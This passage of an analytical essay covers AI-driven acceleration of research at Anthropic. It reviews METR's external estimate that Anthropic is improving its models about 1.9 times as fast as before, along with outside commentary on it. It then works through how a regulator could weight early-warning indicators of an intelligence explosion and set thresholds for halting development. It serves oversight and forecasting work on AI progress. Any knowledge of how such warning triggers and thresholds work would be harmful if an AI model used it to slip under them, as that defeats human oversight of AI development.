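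The second row covers a narrow range. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding once it becomes fast. Producing eight times as much code then requires a large speed-up per hour of coding, by a factor of about 23 in one of Kwa's cases, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. These two effects nearly cancel out when code output has risen about eightfold.

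The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one half for simplicity. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, the first row would fall to 2, the cube root of 8. Researchers may also be writing code that contributes little, such as elaborate tools that nobody would have built by hand. Longer code is probably only part of the explanation. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and by then AI was writing most of the code. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5.

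Anthropic could still be below its threshold with a gain of this size. Kwa cites Greenblatt's formula, in which R&D speed depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computation to the power of 0.45. If computation is fixed, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done make R&D 1.8 times as fast. To double its speed, they would need to get 3.5 times as much done. Code output is useful evidence that AI is helping, but converting it to overall progress again depends on an assumed exponent.

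### A factor just below two

In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company also had an internal system, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and which it did not plan to release.

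METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

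### Eleven weeks of outside access

METR's main assessment, published on 5 November, covered a longer period and more of Anthropic's data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

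METR received the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them, but it did not test the models itself. Using these dates avoids much of the delay in a public index.

The main published measurement is the growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Ratio of new growth rate to old |
|---|---|
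| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption produces much of the spread in the second row, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives to it fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

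Based partly on evidence that METR could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, and METR was uncertain how far the gains would carry over to more open-ended work.

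METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that AI had made it practical to try many ideas that would once have taken a day or two each to implement. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

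In informal polls in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the gain really were twelvefold, it would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast under the spring conversion based on Anthropic's figures, or 2.7 times as fast under the one based on Greenblatt's.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, as METR notes, Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

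METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and it dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

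### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Her reading depends on treating "about twice" as enough. The main estimate of the ratio is 1.9, just short of a strict threshold of 2. If 1.9 is the median and the upper half of the distribution is roughly lognormal, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%, before allowing for uncertainty from the choice of models and method. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, so an official could reasonably declare the threshold crossed without a measured ratio of 2.

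The ratio also depends on the baseline. The policy's threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate, but METR compared the new rate with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that time. If its fastest three generations had improved 20% faster than the average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI may already have been speeding up progress by 2025. In that case, progress without AI would have been slower than the measured baseline, and the ratio should be higher.

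The share of the speedup attributed to AI can partly explain the apparent disagreement with Anthropic's August statement. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as before even though AI has accelerated it "not yet by a factor of 2". The policy's comparison with "the rate we'd expect" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the old trend or the pace Anthropic would now have without AI.

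Cotra also estimates how much more work researchers must be getting done for overall progress to be twice as fast. Capability depends on both training computation and algorithms, and growth in computation has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving at more than twice the old rate, which she puts at two to three times. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and computation matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research is faster, so she raises her estimate to about ten times.

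Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls, but the agreement is weak support for either figure, because Cotra considers her estimate very uncertain and the staff may have misjudged their own speed, as developers did in METR's trial. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter was much lower, although it covered only AI's help with code.

### Combining the evidence by judgement

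METR did not publish a weight for any indicator. Its researchers considered the evidence as a whole, and outsiders can reconstruct only part of how they reached their verdict.

Staff surveys clearly lost weight as evidence during the year. Anthropic used one to support its conclusion in February, but METR gave the October polls little weight despite their dramatic answers, consistent with its criticism in May. If METR had decided how to treat staff surveys only after seeing the twelvefold figure, readers would have had more reason to worry that the figure influenced the decision.

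Some indicators were useful mainly for identifying the cause. Steady growth in training computation is no evidence that AI progress has sped up, but once other data show a speed-up, that steady growth is strong evidence that extra computation didn't cause it. This is hard to represent with a single sum of weights, because the same reading matters a lot for one question and hardly at all for the other. An analyst could keep separate weights for pace and cause, as the volcano model does for unrest and magma.

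All three conditions also have to be true at once. Someone who is 50% sure that the pace has doubled, 90% sure that AI is substantially responsible if it has, and 60% sure that further acceleration will follow if both are true should be only 27% sure of all three. But for the last two, the policy requires only that AI's role be plausible and that further acceleration seem likely, and this person could conclude that both requirements are met. The verdict then depends on whether a 50% chance of a doubling is enough, which the policy does not specify.

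The result also depended on which models were included. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be read as showing a one-off step at Mythos, though he always doubted this, and that the newer internal models rule it out. In his account, adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. An agency that wanted a fixed trigger would have to specify the set of models in advance and would need access to unreleased ones.

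### Evidence for a lasting feedback loop

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion. According to METR, AI was still mainly helping people do research. It could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

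Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what the assessment shows about each.

In the first stage, more capable models provide more research labour. Davidson thinks this labour has increased a great deal while capability scores have risen by only about two years' worth of ordinary progress, so he considers this stage much stronger than he had expected.

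The extra labour must then increase total research effort, even though experiments also need computation. The evidence from Anthropic counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless growth in computation speeds up too. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computation will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson therefore changed his estimate for this stage only slightly.

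In the last stage, greater research effort produces better models. If some of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, research effort must be more productive than he had thought. He raises his estimate of that productivity only slightly because AI labour probably explains most of the acceleration. Someone who doubts that explanation should raise the estimate more, unless hiring or computation for experiments also sped up significantly.

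Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". If AI doubles the pace of research this year and the next doubling takes three years, research will be much faster than before, but the loop will be weakening. Only measurements over several more generations of models can distinguish this from a strengthening loop.

Sceptics can also question whether AI caused the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) emphasises that METR cited no decisive public evidence of the cause. METR itself says the true acceleration could be smaller, for reasons that include non-AI factors and an unusually slow baseline, and warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are nearing their ceilings. These objections are reasonable, but a benchmark near its ceiling can also hide progress, and METR thought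 that automation might be closer than its estimates implied.

For now, Anthropic's acceleration is best treated as a possible first episode. The speedup is probably real and AI is probably an important cause, but nobody knows yet whether progress will keep getting faster.

### How much one hit would teach

Even if 2026 turns out to be the start of an intelligence explosion, it will provide only one observation for each trigger. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and a trigger then fires. The sensitivity s is the probability that the trigger fires in an intelligence explosion, so after this one observation the probability density is 2s, and the probability that the sensitivity lies below s is s². The central 95% of this distribution runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or from 16% to 99%.

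If the false alarm rate is known to be 10%, the weight changes as follows:

| Hits without a miss | 95% range for sensitivity | Range for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% to 97.5% | −1.4 to 2.3 |
| 1 | 16% to 99% | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| 5 | 54% to 99.6% | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 72% to 99.8% | 2.0 to 2.3 |

One hit mostly settles whether the weight is positive or negative. A signal is evidence against an explosion only if its sensitivity is below its false alarm rate, and one hit lowers the probability of this from 10% to 1%. The signal could still be weak evidence or nearly as strong as it could be.

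One episode also would not reliably show which of two indicators is better. Suppose a trigger on an internal index detected the explosion and one on the public index missed it. The range for the first trigger's sensitivity would be 16% to 99%, and for the second's, 1% to 84%. If the two sensitivities are independent, the chance that the first trigger is more sensitive is five in six, which is a reason to prefer it but not to discard the other.

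The lesson is weaker still if the analyst doubts that this was the start of an explosion. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it was, the range after the trigger fires is 5% to 98%, almost as wide as before. There is also a 50% chance that the firing was a false alarm, which would raise the false-alarm rate in the likelihood ratio and lower the weight. The firing will count as the first hit if progress at Anthropic keeps getting faster without a matching increase in staff or chips, but if progress levels off at its new pace, the firing will count as a false alarm and the acceleration as a near miss.

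## How much the weights matter, and a worked combination

Even if the acceleration at Anthropic turns out to be a first episode, the plausible range for each weight will stay wide. Whether this matters depends on how often the verdict changes as the weights vary within their ranges. Psychologists studied a similar problem in the 1970s and found that for many predictions the exact weights make little difference.

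### Equal weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a set of measurements. Expert judges can look at the measurements and make their own prediction. A researcher can fit weights to past outcomes and calculate a weighted sum. Or the researcher can standardise each measurement (subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation), make sure that higher values point to the same outcome, and simply add them up. These are the correlations between prediction and outcome:

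| Outcome | Judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better than equal weights only in the patient sample, which was by far the largest. In small samples, fitted weights partly reflect chance. Dawes cites simulations in which fitted weights needed 15 to 20 observations per measurement to outperform equal weights on new cases. By that rule, fitting weights for seven acceleration indicators would require 105 to 140 observations, including some intelligence explosions.

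Dawes also considered cases where nobody can measure the outcome. A university might want to admit the applicants who will have the most fulfilling careers, but it has no good definition of this and would have to wait 20 years for the results. But it knows that test scores, grades and references probably point the right way, and Dawes would add them up instead of relying on intuition. He argues that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a fitted combination of the features they had recorded did. This is a reason to calculate a score alongside an overall judgement such as METR's on Anthropic.

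Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explained mathematically why equal weights work well. Suppose that k standardised measurements are independent of one another and that their true weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving each a weight of 0.5 explains, on average, k/48 less of the outcome's variance than using the true weights. (Wainer published k/96, but the calculation omits a division by the width of the range.) With three measurements, the true weights would explain about 81% of the variance, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that these assumptions cannot hold for more than three measurements, because four would explain over 100% of the variance.

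For Wainer's argument to apply in practice, each measurement must point in a known direction, and the measurements should correlate positively with one another. Researcher headcount fails the first condition because it could rise or fall before an intelligence explosion, so Wainer would advise leaving it out.

Rozeboom found that the result also depends on how unequal the true weights are. Let v be their standard deviation divided by their average. For uncorrelated indicators on the same scale, the squared correlation between the correctly weighted sum and the equally weighted one is 1/(1 + v²). Correlation between the indicators brings the two sums closer together. With seven indicators, the squared correlations are:

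| True weights | Indicators uncorrelated | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 1 to 3 | 90% | 99% |
| One weight of 10, six of 1 | 35% | 81% |

In the first row, it would be pointless to argue over whether a weight should be 1.7 or 2. Rozeboom concludes that a second digit of precision is generally a waste of effort. In the second row, equal weights are a poor substitute because one indicator matters far more than the rest.

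An intelligence explosion could easily resemble the second row. Suppose one of seven indicators jumps by six standard deviations when an explosion begins, while the other six have yet to move. Anyone watching that indicator alone would notice. But the equally weighted sum rises by only 2.3 of its own standard deviations if the indicators are uncorrelated (6/√7), and by 1.1 if every pair correlates at 0.5 (6/√28). Positive correlation makes equal weights safe for ordinary predictions, but it also makes an abrupt change in one indicator harder to see. A good correlation over the whole record would also offer little reassurance, because nearly all of that record comes from ordinary quarters.

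Dawes defends equal weights mainly for choosing among options. In the 1970s, policymakers in Denver could not agree on how to weigh three properties of police bullets: stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. Researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all of them. The city council, which only had to pick the best bullet available, accepted it. An equally weighted score, like the CDC's scores for viruses, can rank options but does not give the probability needed to decide whether to halt AI development.

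### Stated weight and actual influence

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) says that most composite indicators use equal weights, and warns that this choice can disguise a lack of evidence for any weights. It also explains that the weights in an ordinary weighted sum set how much a rise in one indicator offsets a fall in another. With equal weights, a one-point rise in one cancels a one-point fall in the other, but the two indicators do not necessarily have equal influence on the total.

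Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure an indicator's influence by how much the variance of the total would shrink, on average, if that indicator stayed fixed. For uncorrelated indicators with weights w and standard deviations σ, the influence of indicator i is

wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …)

Suppose an agency scores a capability index and a staff survey, each from 0 to 100. The standard deviation from quarter to quarter is 20 points for the index score and 5 points for the survey score.

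| Stated weights (index, survey) | Influence of the index | Influence of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 94% | 6% |
| 30%, 70% | 75% | 25% |
| 20%, 80% | 50% | 50% |

With equal weights, the survey hardly affects the total. The agency could fix this by standardising both scores first, but correlations between indicators can still distort their influence. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications, each of the two explains 66% of the variation in the total score (the shares overlap), while publications explain 23%. In an acceleration index that gave a third each to the ECI, METR's time horizon and a staff survey, the survey would probably also have less influence than the other two, because they largely measure the same thing.

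The OECD advises against automatically dropping or down-weighting one of two correlated indicators. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, for example, the share of firms that used the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still describe different aspects of adoption.

Well-known indices have these problems. The 2009 Human Development Index gave national income per person a weight of 33% and school enrolment 11%. Paruolo and colleagues found that holding income fixed would reduce the variance of countries' scores by 84%, and holding enrolment fixed by 81%. The index's four indicators correlate so strongly that its weights are "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components each had a weight of 30%, but one explained 64% of the variance and the other 6%. For most of the indices Paruolo and colleagues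 examined, no set of non-negative weights would have given every indicator its intended influence.

Weights that come from likelihood ratios avoid the problem of scale, because each trigger either fires or stays silent. An indicator with a smaller weight can still move the score more. In the earlier example of one expert's answers, a signal from the capability index had a weight of 1.8 and a signal from the staff survey 0.7, but the survey's trigger fires in 40% of ordinary quarters and the index's in only 10%. If the two are independent, the survey accounts for 56% of the variation in their combined score in ordinary quarters. The probability is still right as long as the expert's answers are, but an official who follows the score from quarter to quarter will see more movement from the survey than from the index.

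### Varying the weights

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a verdict depends on uncertain choices. The analyst gives each choice a plausible range, draws random values from those ranges thousands of times, recalculates the result for each draw, and counts how often the verdict changes.

The OECD guide demonstrates this on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by eight indicators. For 23 countries, the analysis varied the scaling of the data, the formula for combining the indicators, the weighting method, and which of 20 experts supplied the weights. It also left out one indicator at a time. A country moved by almost three places on average. On its own, the combining formula explained about 25% of the variation in this average shift, the omission of an indicator 15%, the choice of expert 7% and the weighting method 4%. Including interactions with other choices,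 the total effect was 40% for the choice of expert and 33% for the weighting method.

When the analysts fixed the formula as an ordinary weighted sum, the ranking became much more stable, and the remaining uncertainty came mainly from the weighting method and the choice of expert. It therefore makes sense for an agency to settle its indicators and formula before spending much time on the weights. Results are also easier to count for a warning than for a ranking, because a warning has only two verdicts, act or wait.

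### Three indicators, two sets of weights

The following calibration is illustrative. An agency starts from a 5% probability that an intelligence explosion is under way, and then three triggers fire in the same quarter. One fires when a capability index grows at twice its earlier rate, one when AI does more than half of a company's research tasks, and one when staff say that AI makes them more than three times as fast. The table gives two sets of likelihood ratios, with the sensitivities and false alarm rates behind them:

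| Trigger | Optimistic ratio | Cautious ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 90% / 15% = 6 | 50% / 25% = 2 |
| AI's share of research | 90% / 30% = 3 | 75% / 50% = 1.5 |
| Staff survey | 80% / 40% = 2 | 60% / 50% = 1.2 |

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The optimistic ratios multiply to 36, which raises the odds to 36 to 19 and the probability to about 65%. The cautious ratios multiply to 3.6, which raises the probability to about 16%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent, both during an explosion and outside one.

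In logarithms, the same calculation is:

| | Starting log odds | Index | AI's share | Survey | Final log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.94 | +1.79 | +1.10 | +0.69 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Cautious | −2.94 | +0.69 | +0.41 | +0.18 | −1.66 | 16% |

When all three triggers fire, the relative weights make no difference because only the product of the ratios counts. Three equal ratios of 3.3 would give 65%, the same as the optimistic ratios. The results on equal weights are therefore little reassurance here, since the two sets differ mainly in the assumed overall strength of the evidence.

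Relative weights matter when the signals conflict. If the index trigger doesn't fire but the other two do, the optimistic set gives a probability of 4%, compared with 6% for the cautious set. "Optimistic" refers to the reliability of the indicators, and an analyst who trusts the index more will also lower the probability more when its trigger doesn't fire.

The inputs come from different places, and most of them are very uncertain:

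| Input | Possible source | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of the index | Backtest | 2% to 27%, after 3 firings in 30 quarters |
| Sensitivity of the index | Simulation | 20% to 90%, depending on the mix of simulated explosions |
| False alarm rate of AI's share | Experts | 10% to 80%, if they divide into two camps |
| Sensitivity of AI's share | Experts or simulation | 75% to 90% in this example, but untested |
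| Both rates for the survey | Experts | A likelihood ratio from about 1 to 2 |
| Starting probability | Experts | 2% to 10% |

The first three ranges come from the examples in earlier sections, and the others are assumptions. At their extremes, the first two ranges would allow a likelihood ratio for the index from 0.7 (20%/27%) to 45 (90%/2%), so the gap between 2 and 6 understates the real uncertainty.

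The starting probability matters more than any one of the three ratios in the example. Raising it from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds by 5.4, while switching the index from its cautious ratio to its optimistic one multiplies them by 3.

| Starting probability | Optimistic result | Cautious result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 7% |
| 5% | 65% | 16% |
| 10% | 80% | 29% |

### When to act

Doctors have a standard rule for acting on an uncertain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* explains its classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. The same rule can be applied to a warning of an explosion. Let C be the cost of acting needlessly and L the net loss from failing to act when an explosion is under way. If the probability of an explosion is p, waiting has an expected loss of p × L and acting has an expected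 cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is better when the first is larger, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for medical treatment, in different notation. People can also work backwards from a threshold to the value judgement behind it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

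A regulator with a 20% threshold considers a missed explosion four times as bad as a needless intervention. In the example, the optimistic weights give 65%, so it would act, while the cautious weights give 16%, so it would wait. With a 10% threshold, which implies that a missed explosion is nine times as bad, it would act under either set of weights.

Two sets of weights are only two points in the range, so the agency could also run a sensitivity analysis. The table below starts from 5% and draws each logarithm uniformly from the range between its cautious and optimistic figures. The three weights vary separately in one version and move together in the other, as they would if the same analyst were cautious or optimistic about everything.

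| Threshold | Combined likelihood ratio needed | Verdict is "act", weights varied separately | Verdict is "act", weights moved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 99% | 88% |
| 30% | 8.1 | 78% | 65% |
| 50% | 19 | 11% | 28% |

At the 20% threshold, the cautious verdict holds only if nearly every weight is near the bottom of its range. Starting from the cautious set, switching only the index to its optimistic ratio would raise the probability to 36%. Switching only AI's share would raise it to 27%, and switching only the survey would raise it to 24%. Varying the weights separately therefore makes the decision to act look almost certain. Varying them together is probably more realistic if one disputed assumption, such as how much limited hardware slows research, affects all three sensitivities.

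With the cautious weights and a 5% starting probability, three firings, the strongest evidence this system can produce, raise the probability to only 16%. An agency that used these values and set a 20% threshold for action would never reach it. It would need better indicators, or a response with a lower threshold.

### Cheap and reversible responses

A response that is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent has a low threshold, so the agency can choose it without knowing the weights precisely. In the example, both sets of weights lead to action at a 10% threshold. But this agreement depends on the starting probability. If that probability were 2%, the cautious set would give 7%, which is below the threshold, and the two sets would disagree at 10% as well.

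Reversibility helps because it reduces the harm from a mistake. Suppose a needless year-long halt to development would do 25 units of harm and failing to halt during an explosion would do 100. The threshold for halting is then 25/125, or 20%. If the harm from a needless halt is proportional to its length, a three-month halt would do about 6 units. The threshold would then fall to about 6%, provided the agency could extend the halt in time to avoid the same 100 units of harm. Extra inspections or a temporary limit on how many AI agents do research might have low thresholds for similar reasons.

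A low-cost response can still have a high threshold, because L measures only the loss that response would prevent. A reporting requirement that costs 1 unit but would prevent a loss of only 2 has a threshold of 33%, higher than that of the year-long halt.

Lower thresholds also cause more needless interventions. On the cautious figures, all three triggers fire together in about 6% of ordinary quarters. In another 6%, the index and AI's share fire without the survey, a combination that gives a probability of 11%. An agency with a 10% threshold would therefore act needlessly in about one ordinary quarter in eight, or once every two years. That might be tolerable for inspections, but companies would be unlikely to accept a halt that often.

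### Revising the weights

New data should change the weights, but an agency that can change them whenever it likes could also steer the verdict. The OECD guide says that fixed weights make sense for following how a set of variables changes over time, while weights that express current priorities should change with those priorities. A warning system needs some of both, so the agency could publish a revision rule with the first weights, apply it once a year, and use the new weights only for later quarters. It could also calculate scores with both the old and new weights for a year, as it would after a change of test tasks.

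False alarm rates are easier to revise because each ordinary quarter provides new data. The optimistic 15% for the index corresponds to 3 firings in 20 quarters, and the agency could keep updating that count. But it might count the first quarters of a real explosion as ordinary. Suppose the index trigger fired in all four quarters of an explosion's first year and the agency recorded them as false alarms. The estimated false alarm rate would rise to 7 in 24, or 29%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 3.1, weakening a correct warning. To prevent this, the agency could leave each quarter unclassified until progress had remained steady for a further year.

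The agency should revise an indicator's sensitivity only after an episode that meets a definition written in advance, such as progress that kept getting faster without a matching increase in staff or chips. It also has to decide beforehand how many real cases the original estimate is worth, because choosing after a miss would make it easy to protect a favoured indicator. If the agency treats the index's 90% sensitivity as worth two cases, a single missed explosion lowers it to 60% (1.8 hits out of 3). If the estimate is worth ten cases, the same miss lowers it only to 82%.

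The rule must also cover indicators that have reached their ceiling. These should count as missing, with a weight of zero, rather than as silent. In the worked example, the optimistic weights would give a probability of 4% if the index were recorded as silent and 24% if it were left out.
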